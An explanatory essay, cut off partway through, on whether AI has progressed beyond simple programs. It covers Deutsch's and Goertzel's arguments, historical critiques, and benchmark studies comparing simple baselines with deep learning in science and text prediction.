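# Has AI progress stalled? Modern systems compared with simple programs, and how progress is measured

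## What does it mean to say that AI has not got beyond simple programs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating, proving theorems or holding a conversation. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for nearly as long, critics have said that the results are clever tricks that bring a thinking machine no closer. Critics have repeated this objection through several complete changes of technology. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *QOTD*, chose as a quote of the day computer scientist Judea Pearl's judgement that deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, has given us machines with impressive abilities "but no intelligence".

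The boldest version of this claim comes from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In 2012 he wrote that the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at a machine that can think about anything a person can, "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". The quotation comes from the abridged version of his Aeon essay *Creative blocks* published by the Oxford Martin School (2012). Deutsch knew that chess programs, search engines and chatbots had improved, but he held that they belonged to a different subject, and that nobody in 2012 could program an AGI any better than Alan Turing could have done in 1950.

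### Deutsch's argument and Goertzel's reply

Deutsch argues that the laws of physics guarantee that machines can think. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate whatever a physical object does, to any level of detail, and a brain is a physical object. So some program for thinking must exist, and the puzzle is why sixty years of effort brought nobody closer to it.

Deutsch thinks that only people create new explanations, such as why there are infinitely many prime numbers or why apples fall. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that they do this by guessing and then looking for what is wrong with the guess. Ordinary programming, he argues, has no way of aiming at this ability. Someone who writes a program to convert Celsius into Fahrenheit can state the right output for every input beforehand and check the program against that. If the program is instead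 meant to explain dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from the motion of galaxies, the programmer could list acceptable explanations and check whether the program prints one of them. But those explanations wouldn't be new, because the programmer would already have done the program's job of finding them. The dark matter example comes from the Aeon essay, and readers of the internet forum LessWrong quoted it and criticized it in detail in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*.

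Deutsch also rejects two ways around this problem. One is to breed programs, keeping the variants that do best in each generation. Someone has to judge the variants, and in Turing's test, where a person chats by text and tries to tell whether a machine is answering, the judge must already have the ability the breeder wants to produce. The other is to let the program learn from repeated experience. Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but he wasn't surprised when one began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. He could never have got that explanation from a long run of identical cases.

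If all this is right, a program does not become general by gaining skills, however many it gains. The essay that a blogger reposted in *Aeon Magazine* (2014) compares hoping for an AGI without understanding how one works to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) makes the same point with chess. It argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's design of 1948 came from confining the search more tightly to promising moves, whereas an AGI would be free to play for an amusing position, invent another game, or refuse to play. On this view, the champion program is no nearer to thinking than the beginner. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a talk Deutsch gave in Cambridge, states the idea as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

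Readers on LessWrong mostly criticised Deutsch's dark matter example. One pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test each against the data without a human judge. That seems correct, and it weakens Deutsch's argument somewhat, because a search can find something new even when the programmer has fixed the test in advance. Another reader defended Deutsch, arguing that the whole difficulty is reaching good guesses in a reasonable time, and that nobody would propose at a conference a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post on the essay, uses this difficulty against Deutsch, arguing that Popper tells scientists how to discard hypotheses but not which of the countless possible ones to take up in the first place. If so, Popper's account does not tell a programmer what to write either.

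Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularize the term AGI, replied to Deutsch the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible and that nobody had built one, but disagreed about what was missing. He argued that a mind consists of many components that constantly help one another, which he calls cognitive synergy, and he attributed the delay to weak hardware, scant funding and the difficulty of making the components work together. On his account, building AGI required a lot of engineering, some of which people had already done, but no philosophical breakthrough.

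Deutsch and Goertzel disagree about whether AGI can be built piece by piece. Deutsch finds it plausible that only a single idea is missing, in which case work that doesn't produce that idea brings us no closer to AGI. If Goertzel is right, a good component is progress even while the whole system doesn't work.

Deutsch's argument for the single idea is that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so whatever makes the difference must fit into the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. One of the LessWrong readers gave a strong reply. If thinking takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them, the genetic difference is small, but a machine that starts with nothing still needs all four. Giving it one of the three that apes have would be progress towards AGI, though the machine would still create no explanations. So "no progress whatever" does not follow, even if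 Deutsch is right about what apes lack.

### The words needed for measuring

Deutsch's claim needs hardly any measurement, but other people use nearly the same words to make claims that do need it. Following those claims requires a few terms. A spam filter, which keeps junk out of an email inbox, can illustrate many of these terms.

A *simple program* uses short fixed rules or a few numbers fitted to data. One example is a filter that deletes every message containing the word "lottery". A *baseline* is the simpler method against which people compare a new method's score. A firm selling an expensive new filter should show that it catches more junk than the lottery rule, because otherwise the extra money buys no improvement.

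To make the comparison, the firm needs a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The firm might use a thousand old emails that people have sorted by hand, and give a filter one point for each email it sorts the same way. Some filters learn their rules from examples, called *training data*. The examples held back to test them afterwards are called *test data*. The two sets must be kept separate because a filter could otherwise score well by memorising the answers.

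*Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers on data. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, often billions. Training repeatedly changes those numbers by small amounts in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Face recognition that unlocks a phone relies on a network like this, rather than on rules a programmer wrote to describe facial features.

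A *language model* is a system trained to predict the next piece of text, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word of a message. Companies now usually train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, which produces chatbots like ChatGPT. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Exporting a two-hour home video takes about twice as much compute as exporting a one-hour video, and a faster laptop does the same amount of calculation in less time.

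### Five claims in one wording

Someone who says that AI has not got beyond simple programs may mean any of five things. The names in the table are only labels for referring to them.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | AI has made no progress towards general intelligence. | A machine that creates new explanations, or an accepted theory of general intelligence on which today's systems come out part of the way there. |
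| Parity | Simple programs score as well as modern systems on the same task. | A clear, repeatable lead for the modern system over a well-built simple program, on the same test data. |
| Lost skills | Modern systems fail at things that old programs do. | Modern systems that match the old programs on the old programs' own tasks. |
| Scale | The gains come only from larger computers. | A newer method that beats an older one when both get the same compute. |
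| Stall | Progress was real but has stopped. | Models from after the alleged stop that beat the earlier ones, on a test with room left at the top. |

Whether simple programs do as well as modern AI has to be settled separately for each task. One good example shows that they sometimes do, but people take it, without noticing, as showing that they always do, which one good counterexample would refute. The result also depends heavily on who built the simple program. Researchers promoting a new method have little reason to spend a month improving its rival, so the rival may be weak, and beating a weak baseline proves very little.

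It is relatively easy to check whether modern systems have lost skills that simple programs had, but a lost skill is weak evidence that progress has stalled. A pocket calculator does long multiplication without mistakes, and ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords, still appears in comparisons with current models. A modern system that did worse than either at its own job would have a real defect, but the field could still have advanced. Lorries are an advance in transport even though they cannot follow a donkey up a mountain path. The result also depends on which tools the test allows. A language model that makes mistakes in multiplication may make none when it can use a calculator, and whoever runs the test has to decide whether that counts.

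People who make the scale claim accept that AI systems have improved, but attribute the improvement only to scale. Researchers can test whether scale is the only cause by holding compute fixed and changing the method, or by running an old program on a new machine to see whether it catches up. The stall claim can't be checked without a date for the stall, and commentators have announced several since 2022. Checking it also requires a test that can still register improvement, because perfect scores may mean either that progress has stopped or that the test is too easy.

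Some of the five claims contradict one another, so a critic who makes all of them together weakens the case. If simple programs score as well as modern systems on every task, there are no gains to attribute to larger computers. If AI never moved towards general intelligence, its progress in that direction cannot have stopped.

Benchmarks bear directly on four of the claims, but they cannot settle the generality claim as Deutsch understands it, for a reason he gives in his argument about dark matter. Whoever writes a benchmark decides beforehand what counts as a successful output, but an AGI, in Deutsch's words, has "no fixed, testable criterion" for success. A perfect score would therefore show that a machine does well at something other than what he is asking about, and a score of zero would not support his view either.

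### Earlier forms of the complaint

The critics of the 1960s were responding to very ambitious promises. Marvin Minsky, head of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Around the same time Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both forecasts appear in American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though its examples suggest it was written around 2000.

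Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, had attacked this mood in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the final goal. Dreyfus answered that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. He was making the generality claim nearly fifty years before Deutsch's skyscraper analogy, and he was largely right about the programs of the day, because their early successes did not generalise. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had been working on a General Problem Solver, meant for any problem that rules of thumb could solve, but gave it up as too ambitious in 1967, according to American Heritage. In the 1970s nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does.

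The image gives no way to tell a tree from the first stage of a rocket, since both go up a little and stop. Dreyfus himself misjudged at least one case. He had emphasized how poorly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him.

The US agencies that funded research on machine translation wanted to know whether to keep funding it. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by the Bell Labs engineer John Pierce, told them in *Language and Machines* that it saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. A person had to correct the machine's output, which made the whole process as much work as an ordinary translation. This resembles the parity claim, but with a human translator in place of the simple program. The verdict was sound for the systems of 1966. The committee also warned that early demonstrations on simple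 or specially selected sentences had been misleadingly good, and that warning still applies. It did not conclude that machine translation was impossible, and it recommended further research on language and computers.

The mathematician James Lighthill surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and reported in 1973 that no part of it had yet had the major impact researchers had promised. He blamed what he called the combinatorial explosion. If every step of a problem offers ten choices, there are a thousand possible three-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans, so a program that can search through the possibilities in a toy problem faces far too many in a real one. He thought the successful programs worked because their creators had put in detailed knowledge of one narrow subject.

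That was a fair description of AI in 1973. But with ten choices at each step, a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time, so by Lighthill's arithmetic larger computers should have brought very little progress. Anyone who now credits all the later gains to larger computers has to explain why that arithmetic no longer applies, and the explanation will presumably include a change of method.

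Thirty years later, Minsky made the complaint from within the field, telling an audience at Boston University in 2003 that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s. He meant that researchers had given up on common sense, such as a child's knowledge that a string can pull things but not push them, and had turned to narrow systems and little robots. His complaint combines the claim that AI has stalled with the claim that it lacks generality. In his view, the field had once taken the right approach and then abandoned it.

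He had a point about common sense, which no machine of 2003 had. In the best-known attempt to supply it, staff at the company Cycorp compiled a vast database of facts and rules, which American Heritage compares to a huge dictionary and encyclopedia combined. Minsky had also dropped his old timetable long before, and by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. But his remark left out the work on learning from data that other researchers were doing in those years, and that work grew into deep learning.

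### The AI effect

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Before the match, playing chess at that level had been a standard example of intelligence. According to American Heritage, most people later decided the win showed only that chess comes down to a mass of calculation. This is an example of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the effect as a recurring feature of the field's history, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that people who understand how a system works tend to dismiss it as just computation.

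AI researchers usually bring up the AI effect as a complaint. Deutsch regards their saying, that "human intelligence" is merely our name for whatever we cannot yet program, as one more way of explaining away failure. He is partly right, since people who change their minds about what a task shows may have learnt something rather than unfairly changed the standard. It was reasonable to guess that a machine would need broad understanding to beat a world champion at chess. Deep Blue did it without any, so the guess was wrong and chess stopped being good evidence of understanding.

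A critic may hold that a task requires real intelligence, then conclude that it never did once a machine does it. This reasoning becomes a problem when it can be applied to every success, whether in chess, translation, university examinations or open problems in mathematics. If no success could ever count as progress towards intelligence, the claim that AI has made none is unfalsifiable, because a critic could still make it even if machines could think.

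The remedy is to name the task beforehand, and Deutsch more or less did so in a conversation with Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025. Altman asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity (the problem of fitting gravity together with quantum theory) and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch accepted that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, so such a model would refute his view.

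This is an odd test, though, because it gives no partial credit. Deutsch holds that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing one's motivations. On that view, a system that solves a problem someone else set may have shown nothing relevant, however hard the problem. AI could go from solving toy puzzles to nearly solving quantum gravity and still be making "no progress whatever" until just before it passed the test.

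Other people define general intelligence differently. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and its meaning has since slipped. In early 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived. The commentary defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability, judged by the standard we apply to people, and concludes that language models have both. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which success on well-known tasks is not enough to establish. They see no evidence that any system has reached that original standard. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers design language models to produce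 the outward signs of thought, so treating those signs as proof of thought is circular.

These critics deny that AGI has arrived, which is a much weaker claim than that there has been no progress towards it, and their argument doesn't require the stronger claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to a definition that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. A system that copes with more kinds of unfamiliar task than its predecessor has more of this ability, and a well-made test can detect the difference, although no finite set of tests covers every environment. Test results can therefore count against the generality claim under Legg and Hutter's definition, whereas under Deutsch's the claim stands until a machine produces a new explanation and an account of why it sought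 one.

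## Where do simple programs still match deep learning?

Much of the evidence on whether simple programs score as well as modern systems comes from the natural sciences, where researchers train neural networks to predict things they would otherwise have to measure in a laboratory, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. In several of these fields, simple methods that run on an ordinary computer predict about as well as the networks. The original papers often didn't show this because they didn't compare the networks with a good simple method.

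### Simple baseline strength

A simple spam filter that sorts 88% of a set of emails correctly may be very good or useless, depending on how other methods do on the same emails. If 88 of every 100 emails are wanted, a filter that never deletes anything also gets 88%. Such a filter is a *trivial predictor*, a method that always gives the same answer, such as the most common class or the average value. If a neural network sorts 89% of the emails correctly, the simple filter has done nearly as well, but if the network sorts 99.9% correctly, the simple filter makes over a hundred times as many mistakes.

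Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, proposed a measure that combines the three scores. *Simple baseline strength* is the share of a deep learning method's gain over the trivial predictor that a simpler method recovers:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (deep learning score − trivial score)

Suppose the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the network 0.90 and the simple program 0.88. The network gains 0.40 over the trivial predictor and the simple program gains 0.38, so the strength is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. A strength of 0 means the simple program does no better than a constant answer, and a strength above 1 means it beats the network. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because both differences are then negative and their signs cancel.

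On one of the study's tasks, predicting how chemicals change the activity of genes, the trivial predictor already scores 0.862, where 1 is a perfect match, and the published network scores 0.973. A simple program that scored 0.88 on this task would recover only 16% of the network's gain over the trivial predictor.

### Thirty-six published models

Ellington and colleagues collected 36 prediction tasks from articles that presented deep learning methods, published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and their sister journals. The tasks ranged from predicting the solubility of organic compounds to predicting finger force from nerve signals. For each task, the researchers gave the data to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, and asked it to write a program that made the same predictions. Opus 5 is a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable models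 of its time.

The model could write one script per attempt and run it once, for at most 30 minutes on four processor cores. It had no internet access, graphics processor or pretrained neural networks. The researchers kept the test answers outside the system and scored the predictions afterwards. They ran five independent attempts at each task and took the median strength.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. The model's program matched or beat the published network on 12 tasks. The mean is lower than the median because strength was below 50% on six tasks. All six supplied raw sequences, written-out molecular structures or the coordinates of atoms, rather than a table of ready-made measurements. But the programs matched or came close to the published network on several other tasks with the same kinds of input, so the type of input can't be the whole explanation.

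Many of these programs were not simple. The instructions asked for a reasonable baseline, and the researchers relied on the time limit and modest hardware to keep it small. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees. This method adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and may fit thousands of numbers to the data. The study therefore shows that the particular networks in these articles usually added little to what a competent programmer could get from standard tools in half an hour of computing, not that a few fixed rules can replace deep learning.

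The other 23 of the 180 attempts gave no score because the script crashed before it wrote any predictions. The researchers left these out of the medians. Counting each one as a strength of zero would have lowered the mean to 79.6% and left the median at 95.5%.

Opus 5 may also have had information that a fair contest would have withheld. The documentation for at least 23 of the 36 tasks stated the published network's score. That score could show a programmer that a program needed improvement, but it revealed none of the answers, and the limit of a single run left little chance to act on it. A more serious worry is that Opus 5 may have seen the articles or their data during training.

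An additional experiment on nine tasks, only four of them among the 36, makes it unlikely that memory explains much of the model's success. The median strength was 88% with the full paper and all the data, and 82% without any of the paper's text. With only a tenth of the training examples it was 62%. With none it fell to 17%, although the model could still read the abstract and the test inputs. Most of the success therefore came from fitting the data the model was given.

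The result may not hold for other articles, because every task came from an open-access article with published data, and nobody knows whether authors who keep their data private have better or worse methods. The researchers also compared their scores with the published ones instead of rerunning the networks, and they used a single split of each dataset into training and test examples even where the original authors had averaged over several.

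A strength of 95% also means different things on different tasks. The table gives the trivial and deep learning scores that Ellington and colleagues list for four tasks. The last column gives the score a baseline would need for 95% strength, calculated from the formula.

| Task | Trivial predictor | Deep learning | Score at 95% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of organic compounds (error) | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
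| Speed of enzymes (share of variation explained) | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Interaction energies in layered materials (error) | 211.6 | 9.6 | 19.7 |
| Energies of carbon chains (error) | 11.2 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

For solubility, the difference between 0.96 and 0.95 is too small to matter, and the network has only 14% less error than a constant answer. For enzymes, the network leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained, so matching it isn't much of an achievement. But on carbon chains, a program with a strength of 95% would make three times the network's error, and a chemist might find it useless. A median near 95% is therefore consistent with the network having a negligible or a large advantage, depending on the task.

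The study is hard to use as evidence that AI has made no progress, because a frontier model, Opus 5, wrote all the baselines. It had to work out from the documentation what each task in biology, chemistry or materials science required, choose a method and write a program that ran correctly the first time. On the typical task, its program performed nearly as well as the published work of a team of specialists. No keyword-matching program can do that. The result weakens many published claims for deep learning in science, but it supports deep learning as a way of building general assistants.

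### Predicting what a gene does

The most thorough dispute of this kind is about gene perturbation. Biologists can turn one or two genes in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations to try them all, so several groups have trained networks to predict the results of untried experiments. Some of these are *foundation models*, which are trained on a large general dataset, here millions of cells, so that people can adapt them to many tasks.

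Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other networks on data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. They repeated this with five different divisions of the pairs.

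The simple baseline adds together the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises a third gene's activity by two units on a log scale, and turning up gene B raises it by one, the baseline predicts that turning up both will raise it by three. It uses no data from the pairs. All seven networks had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

Adding up two genes' separate effects can't, by definition, predict an interaction, where the genes together do something that those effects would not lead anyone to expect. Predicting interactions is a large part of what biologists want from these models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the networks they tested identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untouched cell.

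For predicting the effects of perturbing single genes missing from the training data, the baselines were the average over all training perturbations and a small linear model, which multiplies and adds fitted numbers. No network consistently beat either. The researchers then gave the linear model the numerical descriptions of genes that two foundation models had learnt. This hybrid beat the average, but did not consistently beat the linear model on its own. The only approach that consistently won was a linear model first trained on a separate set of perturbation experiments, which helped a good deal. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped very little.

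The comparison was reasonably fair to the networks. The researchers asked the networks' developers to review the code, and when one group sent a correction that made its own model worse, the researchers kept the better result. But three of the foundation models had not been built to predict perturbations, and the benchmark covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Other groups reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, found a simple baseline that beat the leading networks (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). In *Systema*, two kinds of average performed comparably to three established networks on ten datasets. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the average of the training perturbations had a correlation of 0.267 with the measured changes, against 0.076 for GEARS, one of the networks that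 Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested. Both correlations are low. A method that cheats by using the true results to find the most similar training perturbations reaches 0.592, so the data contain a lot of usable information that neither the average nor GEARS extracts.

Defenders of the networks say the problem lies in the scoring. Many perturbations affect a cell in much the same way, and most genes barely respond to any one of them. Predicting the average therefore scores well overall, even though it gives a biologist no information about the particular gene in question. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that this also harms training, because a network that minimises the ordinary error will end up making predictions close to the average. Giving more weight to the genes that do respond improved the predictions. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative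 Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* goes further and attributes the reported failures largely to the metrics rather than the models.

This objection has some force, but the problem remains. If a network's predictions settle near the average, its users get roughly the average, whichever metric a critic prefers. *The Delta Gap* scored the predicted changes themselves, which is closer to what the defenders ask for, and the average still did better.

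Later benchmarks suggest that the answer varies by experiment. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measured how much of each perturbation's predictable effect a simple baseline captures, across nine datasets. Baselines had nearly solved about 40% of the cases, leaving many others that a better model could improve on. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, showed that the choice of data matters as much. They tested a majority vote, which predicts each gene's most common answer in the training data. It was right in 62% to 80% of cases on cleaned and filtered benchmarks, but its performance collapsed on the full data.

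The simplest programs don't always beat other conventional methods. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. It used a public catalogue of what each gene is known to do, and it beat both the neural networks and the linear models. The researchers ran every method with its default settings, so a well-tuned network might have placed higher. They also found that the winner on one common metric changed in 86.7% of cases when they changed how many genes it counted, partly because the usual software copies a single prediction many times and treats the copies as independent evidence.

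*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, says that "the jury is still out". That seems right for the newest models and metrics, but there is fairly strong evidence that addition or an average would have been about as useful to a biologist as the networks that started the debate.

### Small tables

The usual explanation for results like these is that neural networks need a lot of data. This is plausible, and the experiment in which Opus 5 lost nine tenths of its training examples shows that data matter to simple methods too. But a study of invented patient records gives a reason to be cautious about this explanation.

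Hospitals often can't share their patients' records, so researchers train a program on the real records and share artificial ones that resemble them. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, compared three neural networks built for this purpose with four simple methods. The strongest simple method was based on SMOTE, which invents a patient by picking a point between two similar real ones. If one patient is 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and another is 64 with 150, the invented one might be 62 with 145.

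Shrivastava scored each method by training ordinary classifiers on the artificial table it produced and testing them on real records. The study used eight public datasets, cut down to sizes from 200 to 20,000 rows. Shrivastava registered the predictions and the analysis in advance. In 23 of the 24 pairings of a dataset with a network, the network did not beat the best simple method at any size by more than the variation between repeated runs. In the remaining pairing, the network's lead disappeared when the table grew.

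The simple methods won on 62% of the datasets at sizes up to 1,000 rows and on all of them from 2,000 rows upward, although Shrivastava had expected them to do best on the smallest tables. A shortage of data can't explain this pattern, at least within this range.

Many of these wins were close to ties. In 81% of the combinations of dataset and size, the gap between the best two methods was smaller than the variation between runs. The networks are also older types, and an earlier benchmark that Shrivastava cites found that diffusion models, the newest of the three, perform best on tables averaging 80,000 rows when their tuning is unlimited. A hospital would also have to consider privacy, since an artificial patient record created halfway between two real ones may resemble them too closely to publish.

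Other machine learning methods can also give weak results on small tables. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, re-examined random forests meant to predict whether an office worker would like the room warmer or cooler. They repeated the work on one of the original datasets, with 20 people, and on a new one with 72. On the original researchers' metric, a program that always gave the most common answer did just as well as the random forests. The original study had not included a trivial predictor, so its readers could not have noticed this.

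On a 2022 benchmark of 45 tables, methods built from decision trees still beat neural networks on medium-sized data. In 2023, one-layer linear models beat the Transformers then in use, the type of network behind today's language models, on nine forecasting datasets. In both comparisons, the networks had learnt only from the dataset at hand, and later researchers responded by training a network on many datasets first.

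Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that a model trained on millions of artificial tables beat tuned tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In forecasting, Ansari and colleagues (2024) found in *Chronos* that a pretrained model predicted series it had never seen about as well as methods trained specifically for them. The older findings were sound for their time, but they no longer describe what neural networks can do with tables and forecasts.

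### Rivals that nobody tuned

A simple method can also look worse in published comparisons than it is, because researchers may carefully tune their own method but run the older one with its default settings.

In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) measured how common this is in graph learning, which deals with items and the links between them, such as web pages that point to one another or atoms joined by bonds. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper on the same data. In 38.5% of these cases, using the better published score would have closed at least half of the gap between that method and the best one known.

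Some of this is counting error. The software may have mixed results from slightly different test procedures, and a paper that lists dozens of scores counts toward the 67.1% if even one is too low. Even on the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were too low. But the problem was smaller on a group of datasets with public rankings maintained by hand, as one would expect if authors report low figures because they don't know the better ones.

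The simplest competing method in this field is a multilayer perceptron, a small, plain neural network that uses each item's description and ignores the links between items. On a dataset called Cornell, its best known score beats every more elaborate method in 57.3% of the papers that use the dataset. The comparison is a little harsh because that score may have come out after the paper it is compared with. Still, if a method designed to use links can't beat one that ignores them, it has shown no benefit from the links. This doesn't support the usual claim that simple programs match deep learning, since the multilayer perceptron is itself a neural network.

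Comparisons with poorly tuned rivals have misled people in other fields too. In 2019 researchers re-examined neural networks that recommend films or products, and found that simpler rules could often beat six of the seven they managed to reproduce. Among the gene models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues noticed that one network's developers had compared it with a linear model that was easy to beat, because they seem to have set it up to predict no change for any gene absent from its training data.

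*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) describes starting from a fashionable network as a rational response to incentives. Ready-made networks and public datasets let a student produce a full table of results in a short time, and journals and conferences reward quick results that are easy to compare. It takes longer to study what an image has lost and whether anything could restore it, and that work may not lead to a higher score.

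Reviewers could demand better baselines, but they have little time to build any themselves. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, as Ellington and colleagues note. They hope that automatically written baselines will give reviewers a quick check. This seems practical given the 30-minute limit in their experiment, but a journal would have to decide what to do with a sound paper whose network doesn't beat the baseline.

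### When someone has already found the right features

In many cases where simple methods do well, people have already done the hardest part of the work by finding informative *features*, the measured properties that a program receives as input. If a patient's blood pressure largely determines the answer, for example, a program with a few fitted numbers can capture the relationship, and a network with millions of them has little more to learn. The random forest that did best on gene perturbation relied on a catalogue that biologists had spent decades compiling.

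In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) wrote a toolkit of fewer than 1,000 lines and tested it on 124 software engineering problems, such as choosing the settings that make a database run fastest. An 80-line part of the toolkit decides which settings to test next. It got 85% to 95% of the way to the best known result after fewer than 100 tests. Such a short program was enough because a few variables governed the outcome. The decision trees it built used fewer than ten variables, even when thousands were available.

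Menzies and colleagues don't expect this to carry over to translation, writing code, speech or vision, where the input is raw data. A photograph, for example, is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each point, and none of those numbers has much to do with whether the picture shows a dog. If the dog moves slightly to the left, nearly all of them change. Useful features, such as edges, fur and ears, have to be extracted from these numbers, and a neural network with many layers can learn to do that from examples.

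In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that their deep neural network had an error rate of 15.3%, which was 42% lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The runner-up was itself a complex program that combined several classifiers, using features of shape and texture that experts had designed over many years.

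A high simple baseline strength shows that the simpler method works, but the remaining gap can still be important, as this example shows. A trivial predictor that always names the same five categories would be right 0.5% of the time, so the runner-up achieved 87% of the network's gain over that predictor. That figure is slightly above the mean in the study of 36 scientific models, yet the 2012 result persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, and researchers who kept improving the networks reduced the error much further.

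The gap is even wider in protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to calculate that shape from the chain's sequence. The only simple approach that works is to copy the measured shape of a closely related protein, and it fails when no such relative has been measured. In a blind contest in 2020, entrants predicted shapes that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that their network placed the backbone of a typical protein to within 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry, from a specialist group that also used neural networks, was off by 2.8 ångströms.

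## How much better do modern models predict text than programs that count words?

Text prediction allows a closer comparison than protein folding, where simple programs can hardly compete. A program that only counts words can attempt the same task as a frontier model, and a tester can score both by the same rule. The tester shows the program a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave each word before that word appeared. Language models learn this task in the first stage of their training, called *pretraining*.

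### How a program predicts by counting

An *n-gram* is a run of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the previous few in its training data. Suppose the training data consist of three sentences: *the dog chased the cat*, *the cat chased the mouse* and *the cat slept*. A 2-gram model counts only pairs of neighbouring words. *The* occurs five times, followed by *cat* three times, *dog* once and *mouse* once, so the model gives *cat* a probability of 3/5, and *dog* and *mouse* 1/5 each. *Cat* is followed once by *chased*, once by *slept* and once by the end of a sentence, so each gets 1/3. *Chased* is followed by *the* both times, so *the* gets a probability of 1.

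Now the program meets a new sentence, *the cat chased the dog*. Given the first word, its predictions for the other four are:

| Next word | Probability | Natural logarithm, without the minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chased | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| the | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| dog | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The usual score for such predictions is *perplexity*. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

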